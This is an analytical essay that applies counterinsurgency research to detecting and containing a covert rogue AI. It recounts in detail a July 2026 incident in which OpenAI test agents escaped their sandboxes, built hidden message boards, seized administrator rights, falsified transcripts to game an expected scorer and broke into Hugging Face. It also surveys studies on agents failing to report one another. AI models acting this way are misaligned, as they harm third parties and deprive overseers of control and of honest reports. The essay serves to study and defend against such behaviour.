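# What Counterinsurgency Research Implies for Detecting and Containing a Covert Rogue AI

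## Insurgencies, rogue AI and the July 2026 Hugging Face attack

An insurgency is an organised, lasting campaign against a stronger authority by a group that avoids open battle and hides among civilians. Counterinsurgency is everything a government and its allies do to defeat or contain it, which can include patrols and raids as well as courts, clinics and roads. Guerrilla leaders and the officers who fought them wrote much of the older literature. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan made government agencies more willing to share detailed records, which let economists and political scientists test which measures reduced violence.

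A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the intentions of those responsible for it and is outside their effective control. If it tried to stay hidden, it would share some of an insurgent group's problems. It would be weaker than the states and companies looking for it, and it would have to hide among ordinary computing, commerce and conversation, much as guerrillas hide among villagers. Whether research on insurgents helps against such a system is an open question. Nearly every connection between the two is inferred, since the evidence on insurgency comes from wars between people and the evidence on AI comes from tests and a handful of incidents, most of them in 2026.

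### Why a stronger side can lose

An army that outguns a rebel group can destroy any unit it finds, so the rebels try to stay hidden. They ambush a patrol or bury a bomb, then put their weapons away and go home. Soldiers who arrive an hour later cannot tell them from the other villagers, and tanks and aircraft are of little use. The army can wait for the next ambush or guess who the rebels are, but wrong guesses hurt people who had no part in the fighting. The rebels can succeed without winning battles if they last until the government or its foreign allies tire of the war.

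*The Empiricists' Insurgency* (Berman and Matanock, 2015), a review of quantitative research on these wars, calls a conflict irregular when government forces have a clear advantage in the means of coercion (munitions, manpower, equipment, air support and communications). Examples include Afghanistan, Iraq, Malaya and Vietnam. A conflict is symmetric when the two sides have comparable means, as in Bosnia or in Liberia, where both were weak. (The review also refers to symmetric "insurgencies", a wider use of the word than the one above.) Irregular conflicts made up 54% of the conflicts within states between 1944 and 2004, according to a count the review takes from other scholars, though they have become less common since the Cold War ended.

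The distinction matters because information about the enemy is worth more in an irregular war than in a symmetric one. In a symmetric war, knowing where an enemy commander sleeps achieves little if he sleeps in a bunker far behind his own lines. In an irregular war, the same knowledge may let the government capture or kill him by morning. Civilians who saw insurgents plant a roadside bomb have information the government lacks, and one theory of insurgency is built on what makes them share it. A conflict can also combine both types or shift between them. Berman and Matanock described the war against Islamic State in 2015 as having fronts of both kinds, and they expected Western intervention to make it more asymmetric.

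Any comparison between insurgencies and rogue AI assumes an irregular conflict. Governments and companies own the data centres and run the networks and the banks. They can switch off a machine running a rogue AI once they identify it, but identifying it would be difficult. If AI systems could match their opponents in open conflict, the findings from irregular wars would lose most of their use, for the same reason that a good informer could not have decided the war in Liberia.

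### What an AI needs in order to run

Three terms from the AI industry come up repeatedly. The weights are the file of numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model. Compute is the specialised hardware, which someone may own, rent or steal. An inference provider is a company that runs models on its own hardware and sells access to their answers, so customers can use a model without having its weights.

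Most of the systems in question are agents, which are models connected to tools, such as a command line or a browser, that work through a task in many steps. An agent running on its developer's compute stops when the developer ends the job, however far it has reached into other people's systems, but a copy of its weights on hardware that the developer does not control would keep running. Copying its weights to such hardware would bring an AI closer to the position of an insurgent than any other step it could take. The agents in the best-documented incident so far did not do this.

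### The attack on Hugging Face

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets online for much of the research world. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into its systems during a test that was supposed to keep them off the internet. There are two long accounts of the attack: the technical report that OpenAI published in August, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The second is by two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrusted AI under control.

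The behaviour behind the attack had begun two months earlier. On 8 May, according to OpenAI, an agent in training was given a spreadsheet task that required files it could not access. While looking for a way around the block, it happened to leave a file in Artifactory, the internal store from which OpenAI's agents downloaded software packages. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. More agents found the notes and added their own, turning the store into a message board. An internal team observed some of this in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a test run that was using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had already obtained administrator rights over the store by then. On 4 July their traffic caused the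 store to fail, and OpenAI took it offline. The switch to a new store on 6 July erased the messages. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand that a message board had existed or why it mattered.

Testing resumed on 7 July, and within about a day the agents had a new board. OpenAI had erased the old messages, but the main model involved had trained during the weeks the first board was in use. OpenAI believes this training rewarded improvised communication and made the idea more likely to recur.

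The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must use a specified flaw in a target program to capture a "flag", a secret string that proves the attack worked. Some of the tasks seem to have no solution. In OpenAI's own runs, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Tens of thousands of agents were running at once, some with budgets that let them work for days. Each worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and was supposed to have no contact with the others.

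Late on 8 July, an agent that came to call itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for help where agents in other sandboxes would find it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Roughly 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model with some of its safeguards switched off for the test.

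The agents were trying to pass the test. Within hours they had worked out how it generated its flags, so any of them could produce the right string without attacking anything. But they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. They spent the next several days working out how to fool this scorer. OpenAI did not use one, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags.

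Wijk and colleagues inferred these motives from the agents' chains of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it acts. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face more to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already convinced that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal.

Work on the board passed from agent to agent. About ten hours after the first message, a new agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget introduced itself. PHASEONE10841 sent it a compressed file of findings and projects in progress and let it take over. The successor divided the problem into several lines of research and sent out hundreds of assignments, which other agents often split and passed on. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received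 work that began with this coordinator. Some agents recruited others whose budgets were nearly used up, pressing them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but would tell the rest something about the scorer. Agents ended all the time, but the work continued because the tools and results stayed on the board. But agents also duplicated one another's work and quarrelled over shared equipment, and after cases of impersonation they devised a scheme for signing messages.

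The attack grew out of this research. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them. Early the next morning the same agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers disclose unrelated data when they processed it. After a second agent reproduced the trick, the share of active agents taking part rose from about a fifth to more than nine tenths, and about 700 joined in total. That afternoon one of them ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. OpenAI says its agents executed code on 41 production machines, downloaded four private code repositories, and went from the first foothold to high-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

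### Discovery and shutdown

The attack had mostly subsided before anyone tried to stop it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at once. Wijk and colleagues think an unrelated process killed them. The remaining agents had found nothing useful about the scorer, and activity declined. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were. The Institute for Security and Technology notes in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* that Hugging Face had relied substantially on its own AI-based defences to detect the intrusion.

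Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stressed that OpenAI did not know its agents had attacked another company. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. It discovered its agents' role through a separate burst of activity on its own systems. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the store, and used them to make themselves administrators again. Other agents were spreading through OpenAI's research systems the same day. An alert followed, and on 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in its own clean-up. Both companies had also found the same outside account,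 which the agents had used for storage.

According to OpenAI, in the first hours of 20 July responders disabled 311 repositories that had carried messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. They then blocked the test, cut off most outbound traffic and began to rebuild the affected systems. By 23 July the company reported that it had shut down every job using that family of models and locked away the weights. Six days later it found one more version of the model still running with little traffic and shut it down too.

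Although the board was secret, the agents put little effort into hiding from people. They worked hard at falsifying their own transcripts, and at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 that the investigators reviewed contain a falsified result. The falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious trials meant to fool the automated scorer. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the findings, that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. OpenAI still missed the attack for more than a week. Its monitoring had picked up earlier stages, but the people who read the alerts did not realize what the alerts meant.

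*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* is narrow in scope, and its authors explain its limits at length. They spent six days at OpenAI and mainly studied one week, 7 to 13 July. They did not cover the earlier message boards or the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. They answered seven questions agreed with OpenAI, none of which covered how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had gone, or whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI did not pay them, but it could redact non-public information. The authors say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing beyond what they note. One commenter on the LessWrong copy objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for independence.

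Another weakness is that the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, because there was far too much material to read themselves. They caught these agents making errors, found them too ready to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, and could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. The outline of the attack is well established, since two companies' records and two reports agree on it, but the finer claims about motive deserve more caution.

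### Which kinds of rogue activity have happened

Oliver Sourbut, who works on AI safety, sorts rogue activity into four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and infiltration as an insider. The agents of July 2026 broke out when they left their sandboxes for the internet, and broke in when they entered Hugging Face. They also acted partly as infiltrators, creating accounts for themselves and gaining administrator rights inside OpenAI, the company that ran them. They did not fully escape, which would have meant running on compute beyond OpenAI's reach. OpenAI ended the episode by stopping jobs on machines it controlled.

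Full escape most resembles an insurgency, because the defender would have to find the system before using any advantage in force. Long-lasting infiltration is the second-closest type. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* similarly distinguishes rogue deployments inside a developer's own data centres from those outside, which run on stolen weights.

A few months before the attack, METR had examined whether AI agents at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the four companies gave its staff access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they monitored them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start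 small rogue deployments, which its *Progress Report* (2026) calls "minimal", but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected the robustness of such deployments to grow substantially within months.

This judgement about what could happen is based on tests and on what the companies chose to share. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn from the exercise without public notice, and METR admits that it sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor central. The events of July support the first half of the conclusion fairly well. They provide less evidence about the second half, because the agents that built the board were trying to pass a test and hardly tried to survive a search.

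Other incidents came to light over the summer. In early August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that agents in its own trials had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity" against real people and organisations. Fortune (2026) reports that agents used fake profiles, attacked service providers and wiped the evidence afterwards. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* adds that some tried to trick people into adding malicious code to a public software project. According to a trade newsletter, ZURB's *AISI Anthropic and OpenAI agents faked identities to phish real people*, agents acted against real people on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of one exercise. In the same week, OpenAI announced another case of its models hacking companies. It has kept a public page of such findings since, and its *The Hugging Face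 incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, updated in September, still ranks the July attack as the most severe it has identified.

In these reports, "sustained" means lasting the length of a test. Nobody has publicly documented an AI that kept up a hidden campaign in the outside world, on its own compute, while people were looking for it, though a successful campaign might go undocumented. The known cases all began inside a developer's or tester's systems. Accounts of what an escaped AI would do, including METR's separate analysis of how rogue copies might multiply, are still forecasts.

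### The dispute over the word "rogue"

News outlets typically presented the July attack as a revolt, as in ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), but many security specialists disliked the word "rogue". When Scientific American asked Alan Woodward whether the agent had run amok, he said no. Salvatore Stolfo, cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority*, holds that none of the models went rogue, since they pursued the goals they were given.

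Others see the attack as an ordinary security failure described in frightening terms. Experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blamed preventable weaknesses in human-built test environments, and the article notes that the laboratories had deliberately relaxed the models' safeguards. Practitioners had seen this behaviour before. In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026), Evan Peña of the security start-up Armadin describes an agent that tried to break out of the machine hosting a simple exercise because the answer might be outside, and another executive accuses the big laboratories of "fear-mongering".

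Lax security and oversight explain a good deal of the attack. OpenAI's agents shared a single credential, and its staff let a run continue after an alert had exposed the message board. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise systems outside their task could fall to less than one per cent of the earlier rate under the instructions and software it uses for a commercial coding product. But the agents also exploited previously unknown flaws in the store's software, which better security practice would not have removed. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that tighter security alone will prevent a repeat. OpenAI first treated the attack as mainly a security problem and has since attributed it to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

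Stolfo's argument better fits a case at Anthropic in which, according to Infosecurity Magazine, a configuration error exposed real systems to a model that mistook them for part of its exercise. OpenAI's agents had instructions to use only one specified flaw. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined it because they expected it to help the group cheat. At least one agent read the same messages, called the activity malicious and did not take part.

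None of this requires malice, and neither does the definition of a rogue AI given at the start. The agents were rogue in the plain sense of the word because people at OpenAI did not intend the attack, did not know of it while it was happening and did not control the agents carrying it out. The sceptics are right that these agents had no cause beyond the test, and that matters more for a comparison with insurgency than whether they are called rogue. Insurgents hide because they intend to still be operating next year, and nothing in the published transcripts suggests that the July agents were planning that far ahead.

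## Getting reports from the people, companies and AI agents that see it

Insurgents live among people who notice what they do. A tip is information about hidden activity that a bystander chooses to give to the authorities, and much recent research on insurgency examines what makes people give tips. An AI in hiding would also have bystanders, most of them companies and some of them other AI agents.

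### The information model

Berman and Matanock describe irregular war as a contest among three parties. Rebels choose how often to attack. The government chooses how much to spend on hunting them and how much on services such as courts, clinics and protection from crime. Civilians choose whether to give the tips that let the government use its greater strength. Rebels attempt fewer attacks when they expect civilians to inform, because more of the attacks would fail. Civilians inform when they would be better off if the government controlled their neighbourhood. Each side therefore has a reason to make itself useful to civilians, whether or not it cares about their welfare.

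The model assumes that civilians respond to incentives, so neither side has their loyalty permanently. It also assumes that they can inform anonymously, for instance by phoning a tip line, and that information is the most important thing they can give, ahead of food, shelter or recruits. Berman and Matanock also assume that neither side sets out to intimidate civilians, which they admit is a strong assumption. The model leaves out tips to the rebels because a weaker force can do less with them.

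Five predictions follow:

1. Both sides will provide services in the territory they hold, and will provide more where information is worth more.
2. Government services will reduce rebel violence, particularly if a project meets a local need and the government can withdraw it when tips stop coming.
3. Services and security will strengthen each other. Aid workers achieve more when soldiers protect them, and soldiers with more strength in the area can do more with each tip.
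4. A side that harms civilians will lose some of their help.
5. New ways of informing anonymously will reduce violence.

Berman and Matanock expect people to give fewer tips if rebels can find out who informed, because informants then risk revenge. They still expect some tips, since a tip can be worth a great deal where information is scarce. They also expect people to keep their views to themselves until enough others have spoken up that any one person is unlikely to be punished.

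### Tests in Iraq, Afghanistan and the Philippines

Much of the evidence comes from the Commanders' Emergency Response Program, a fund that let American battalions and brigades in Iraq and Afghanistan pay for local projects. As the first prediction would suggest, the money went disproportionately to the places where the army expected the most violence, rather than to the largest or the neediest. Eli Berman, Jacob Shapiro and Joseph Felter estimated that in Iraq, each dollar spent per resident reduced violence by 1.6 incidents per 100,000 people over half a year. At the worst of the war there were 59 incidents per 100,000, so at that rate it would have cost about $37 per resident to prevent them all, though nobody tried spending on that scale. The army also didn't choose districts at random, so the estimate depends on how well the researchers adjusted for more money going to more violent places.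 A later study of Afghanistan from 2011 to 2013 reached a qualitatively similar result.

The design of the projects mattered more than the total spent on them. In Iraq, a dollar spent on projects with budgets under $50,000 reduced violence about five times as much as a dollar spent on larger ones. Berman and Matanock's explanation is that officers usually plan small projects with local people and can stop them quickly if cooperation ends. It is easier for an army to stop paying to run a village well than to take back a power station. Small projects also worked better where a team of 9 to 15 development specialists lived in the district and advised on them.

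Security mattered too. In districts without troops, none of the three aid programmes compared produced a statistically significant fall in violence. Most of the $32 billion the US military spent on reconstruction in Iraq did not reduce violence in the district where it was spent.

Some aid increased violence. Benjamin Crost, Joseph Felter and Patrick Johnston studied a World Bank development programme in the Philippines that was open only to poorer municipalities, which let them compare those that narrowly qualified with those that narrowly missed out. The increase came when people expected a project to arrive. One explanation is that armed groups fight over money they can seize or territory they can tax. Another is that rebels attack a project because they fear it will win people over. In an experiment, the same researchers found that conditional cash payments to households reduced violence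 and rebel influence in Philippine villages. They suggest that rebels find it hard to extort cash from individuals, and that families saw the payments as depending on cooperation.

Job schemes have a weaker record than their popularity suggests. In Iraq, Afghanistan and the Philippines, higher employment was associated with more violence. Berman and Matanock point out that an insurgency needs only a small force, and only at night, so a man could fight for it and still work on an aid project by day. If success depends on getting information, keeping young men busy does little to help.

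The evidence on phones is more divided. Shapiro and Nils Weidmann found that violence fell in outlying parts of Iraq as mobile coverage reached them, which fits the fifth prediction. Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach found more violence in parts of Africa with coverage, and argued that phones help armed groups organise. Both results could be right, because phones help rebels coordinate everywhere but help informers only where the government is strong enough to act on a call. In many African conflicts, the two sides have been more evenly matched.

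These studies measured spending, coverage and attacks, and inferred that people passed on information without observing the tips themselves. Berman and Matanock call this evidence indirect and suggest that records from tip lines could fill the gap. They say the evidence on revocable aid is also indirect, because outsiders seldom see the bargain between an officer and a village. In an experiment in Afghanistan, a scheme that used mobile phones to reduce electoral fraud left people more willing, a few months later, to share information about rebels with the government, but the researchers did not measure whether people actually called in tips. The evidence that small, secure and revocable projects worked in two American wars is fairly strong, but the evidence for why they worked is weaker.

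### Who the bystanders are when an AI is hiding

Nobody has tested the model on an AI in hiding, so applying it to companies and users is inference. One clear difference from the villages is whether witnesses understand what they see. A villager who sees a neighbour burying a bomb knows what it means. In the July attack on Hugging Face, several people saw part of the activity and did not understand it. OpenAI staff had read an alert about the message board and let the run continue. Some owners of restricted datasets received access requests from the agents and approved them, according to Wijk and colleagues. Better incentives would not have helped, because these people did not know they had anything to report.

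Cloud companies and inference providers would probably see the most. A cloud company can see who rents a machine, how they pay, how heavily they use it and where it connects. An inference provider can also read the questions and answers if it keeps them. During the July attack, the agents gained control of a sandbox that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud company, but did not break into Modal's own infrastructure. They used the sandbox to reach the internet from 9 July, and later to stage the attack. On 13 July, Hugging Face, the victim, contacted Modal to get them locked out. The Decoder reports that OpenAI later said the agents had also compromised credentials on four other platforms, which means that evidence of the attack was spread across several companies.

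A provider that reports a customer may lose the customer's business, break a promise of confidentiality or face a lawsuit if the report is wrong. Legal protection for reports made in good faith would reduce those risks, as would a rule that an honest false alarm carries no penalty. A tip is useful only if the stronger side acts on it in time, and a team that replied after the weekend would have missed the whole July attack. The nearest equivalent to revocable aid might be to protect providers from lawsuits only as long as they report promptly.

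Governments have already settled many of these questions for banks. An American bank must report transactions that it finds suspicious, must not tell the customer, and has legal protection if the customer sues over the report. People often complain that this system produces more reports than investigators can read. A bank would also see only an account in the name of a person or firm, and would have no sign that an AI was giving the instructions. Asking banks for more reports would achieve little unless someone first told them what to look for.

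An employer might discover that a remote contractor is an AI, or that an AI tool it pays for has opened accounts nobody requested. Reporting this would mean admitting to poor checks and possibly giving up cheap, competent work. The first prediction of the information model has a counterpart here. Rebels win silence by settling disputes and keeping order, and a hidden AI might win it by paying its bills on time and doing the job well. An employer with no complaint of its own would report the AI only if it believed that the danger to others outweighed its own convenience, or that keeping quiet carried a legal risk.

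Employees of AI developers, by contrast, may recognise what they see, but they owe their employer a duty of confidence. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) adopts the scholar Peter Jubb's definition of whistleblowing, in which a person with privileged access deliberately discloses wrongdoing to an outside body that could put it right. Such disclosure breaks an obligation of secrecy for the sake of the public. Anonymity helps these employees more than it helps a cloud company, whose report usually reveals its source because only one company held the records.

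Ordinary users would see small parts of an operation, such as an odd message or a fake profile like those that agents created in the British government trials last summer. Reporting takes a few minutes, but most users cannot tell an AI acting alone from a fraudster using AI, and people who never hear back tend to stop reporting. Easy anonymous reporting also makes it easy to submit false reports. Berman and Matanock mention anecdotes of insurgents feeding false information to tip lines, and an AI could write far more false reports than a guerrilla band could. Company reports with records attached would be harder to lose among the false ones.

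The July investigation shows that reporting has drawbacks even for a company that cooperates. Wijk and colleagues write that, while drafting, they were aware their account might discourage AI developers from bringing in outsiders after the next serious incident. Investigators who depend on such invitations have to consider that risk, and Wijk and colleagues say it affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions.

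### Whether AI agents report other agents

AI agents may become the most numerous bystanders. They already work alongside one another, read shared files at all hours and can tell an intrusion from routine maintenance. But none of the agents on the July message board told a human about the attack.

Wijk and colleagues searched their transcripts for any agent that considered alerting people to the hacking or cheating. They found ten possible cases and judged between three and six to be real. None of the agents in these cases alerted anyone. They don't say clearly whether they searched an earlier set of 285 transcripts or the later set of about 1,300, so the share of agents that considered alerting people is between 0.2% and 2%. Their software was also prone to error and could have missed cases.

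The agents' reasons are more useful than the rate. One agent found exposed credentials, considered reporting them and decided that this was not its task. Others thought they had no way to reach a person, but didn't look for a way. Some treated the message board as the proper authority. One agent that found a private key in some logs posted a call for urgent containment to the board, where its readers were other agents. The agents sometimes restrained one another, but they did so among themselves. When one asked for permission to email the owner of a restricted dataset from a hijacked account, another refused because this would be social engineering, and the first agent obeyed.

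Loyalty to other agents played some part. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour found that 21 cited helping their peers or strengthening the group as a reason, while 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it. The agents also had something to lose by reporting, because most had been trying to cheat. This made them more like rebels who might defect than like civilians. Defectors can be good sources. Berman and Matanock cite research finding that paramilitaries in Colombia learned more from rebel defectors than from civilians. But defectors usually want some assurance about what will happen to them, and an agent that expects to fail its task if it confesses has none.

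In *Avalon-M1*, published in November 2026, Zarov, Course and colleagues recreated the situation with a model of 120 billion parameters, well below the frontier. They trained it to work in teams whose members all received the same reward, and tested ten versions saved at different points in training, with 30 runs each. In one scenario, other agents pressed the model to join an attack on a simulated model-hosting service to get credit for unsolvable tasks. It never joined. In the earliest version tested, an agent reported the plan to the evaluation team in 77% of runs. That fell to 20% with twice as much training, at most 3% with three times as much, and zero by the end.

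Reporting declined even though the agents usually noticed the problem and considered reporting it. For most of training, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluators in 97% of runs or more, and in the final version at least one still did in 70% of runs. The pattern was similar in a second scenario, where agents could have taken control from a human committee. None did, but the share of runs in which an agent wrote to an independent inspector fell from 100% to 7% or less. In a third scenario, almost every agent refused to sign a doctored safety report. The share that also told the regulator fell from 68% to below 40%, recovered to 68%, and finished at 53%, which was not a significant change overall.

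Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting faded because nothing in training rewarded it. They did not train a comparable model to work alone, so they cannot tell whether the shared reward caused the decline. They also changed the model that played the other agents for the last three versions, though reporting had already collapsed by then. Some of the decline may have little to do with working in a team. Agrawal and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, found that single agents blew the whistle less often when their tasks were more complex or when they had other options.

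Leading models do much better in simpler conditions. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) placed 19 models in small teams where a scripted colleague falsified or hid a result and asked the model to go along. To pass, the model had to report the facts to the person accountable for the result. The five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did so every time. The weakest model passed 38% of the tests.

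The result changed when the models had more to inspect. In another task, each teammate submitted code and a log, and one had deleted entries from its log to hide a forbidden edit. Two Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, never gave a false all-clear when reviewing one or four teammates. When reviewing sixteen, they did so in 74% of runs, usually because they had opened a few of the logs and then described them all. OpenAI's two models opened every log in every run. Whenever a frontier model opened the altered log, it reported the deletion. This failure is more encouraging for a defender than silence, because software can check whether an agent has opened every file it vouches for.

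Several differences might explain the contrast with July. The teamwork tests involved a single offender and a named person to tell, and the model under test had done nothing wrong. The July agents had hundreds of peers doing the same thing, no obvious person to tell, and their own cheating to account for. Nearly all of them also ran on the same model, which weakens the comparison with a village more than the other differences do. A thousand villagers will include people with grudges, rival families and a few unusually brave people, and only one of them needs to call. Copies of a model share the same training, so if one is disposed to keep quiet, most of the others probably are too. Agents that run on a different developer's model might make better witnesses, though nobody appears to have tried this in a real deployment.

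The excuse that reporting was not its task also resembles how AI agents behave in ordinary teams. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) had Anthropic models build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. No program could meet both the task's safety goal and its cost goal. A manager agent with eight coding agents generally produced less safe software than one agent working alone. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The agents in teams ran fewer checks on the whole system, and they often ignored or explained away problems they saw outside their own part. Group chats helped only partly, and having agents review one another's work did not close the gap. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible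 for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down what safety required.

These agents were neglecting a product's safety, so the remedy may not work when agents are concealing a crime. Still, giving an agent the job of reporting and a working address for a human directly answers two of the excuses from July, that reporting was not the agent's task and that it had no way to report. Developers could also design tests so that agents don't fail for reporting. Zarov and colleagues plan to try rewarding reports during training.

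*Whistleblowing and the machine* goes further and argues that artificial agents should be able to blow the whistle on wrongdoing. The objection is that such an agent will sometimes be wrong, and could send a company's private data to strangers because of a misunderstanding. Srinivasan and colleagues similarly say that staying within an assigned task is often sensible, and that agents that take the initiative can cause harm. A fixed channel to a named human team avoids much of this risk, but it would not help if the team did not understand what it was reading, as happened at OpenAI in June.

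### Where a report can go today

Formal reporting channels mostly serve developers that already know their own model has caused trouble. As passed in 2025, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk to life. It also directs the office to accept reports from the public and protects certain employees who raise the alarm. But losing control of a model counts as an incident only if someone dies or is injured. A break-in like July's would have to qualify under a separate category, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable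 general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

A company attacked by AI agents it cannot identify has to report the attack through the channels for ordinary cybercrime. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. If victims could send the details of stolen credentials to every large AI developer at once, and each developer had to search its systems for them within hours, OpenAI might have found the Hugging Face credentials in its own files a week earlier.

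## Searching ordinary activity and confirming what has been found

Without a tip, a defender has to search ordinary activity for signs of a rogue AI. Companies already search this way for fraud and break-ins. A rogue AI would be harder to find because it would hold very few accounts among millions of legitimate ones, and even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when its target is that rare.

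### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose cloud companies have 10 million accounts in total and a rogue AI runs 20 of them. A detector that catches 95% of the AI's accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest would flag 19 of the 20, along with about 10,000 innocent accounts. An investigator who opened a flagged account at random would have about a 1 in 527 chance of finding one of the AI's. At an hour per account, one person working full time would need about five years to check them all.

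The problem is the low base rate, which is the share of all cases that are of the kind being sought. Here it is two in a million, or odds of about 1 to 500,000. A flag is strong evidence because it multiplies those odds by 950 (95% divided by 0.1%), but that only raises them to about 1 to 526.

If a second check on the flagged accounts catches 80% of the AI's accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones, about 15 true cases and 100 false ones remain, so roughly one in eight belongs to the AI. However, the two checks together miss five of the AI's 20 accounts, one at the first check and four at the second.

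The second check achieves this only if it is independent of the first, meaning that innocent accounts that fail the first check are no more likely than other innocent accounts to fail the second. If the first looks for heavy use at night and the second for heavy use at weekends, a weather-forecasting firm will fail both. If half the innocent accounts on the first list also fail the second check, 5,000 remain instead of 100. A check based on a different kind of record, such as payments or the customer identity checks that some cloud providers make, would remove more of these innocent accounts. Both checks can also miss the same AI, since one careful enough to pass the first may be careful enough to pass the second.

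A tip helps by narrowing the search. Suppose a victim reports that an intruder came from a small hosting firm with 1,000 accounts, one of which belongs to the AI. The original detector would probably flag that account, along with about one innocent one, so about half of its flags there would be right. Its flags are more reliable there because the tip has raised the base rate from one in 500,000 to one in 1,000.

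### Data mining for terrorists

The same arithmetic applied when American officials considered searching records of ordinary life for signs of terrorist planning after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Jeff Jonas, an engineer at IBM, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, examined the idea in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006). They argued that searching whole populations for patterns of behaviour that supposedly predict terrorism would fail, but they accepted searches that start with a known suspect and trace links to other people.

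They argued that such patterns can't be learned from so few cases. Banks build fraud models from many thousands of known frauds a year, but major terrorist attacks came years apart and each was planned differently. If an agency looked for anything unusual instead, terrorists could evade it by behaving as normally as possible. They also argued that there would be too many false alarms, since a test that was 99% accurate would wrongly flag about 3 million people in a country of 300 million.

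Their main example is a list that Hank Asher, the owner of the data company Seisint, drew up after the attacks. Asher searched for people with characteristics that might suggest ties to terrorists, including ethnicity and religion, and named 1,200 as the biggest threats. Five of them were hijackers, and the other 14 hijackers were not on the list. Jonas and Harper treat this as a failure, since more than 99% of the list was wrong even though Asher already knew who had attacked and how. Still, hijackers were more than 60,000 times as common on the list as in the general population, so it would have been a useful place to start if anyone could have produced it beforehand.

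Jonas and Harper thought that following leads would have worked better. The CIA had known about two of the hijackers since early 2000, and one was in the San Diego telephone directory under his own name. When the FBI began to look for one of the two in August 2001, it gave the job to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. The hijackers also shared addresses, telephone numbers and credit cards, so finding two could have led to others. Jonas and Harper admit that this argument also relies on hindsight.

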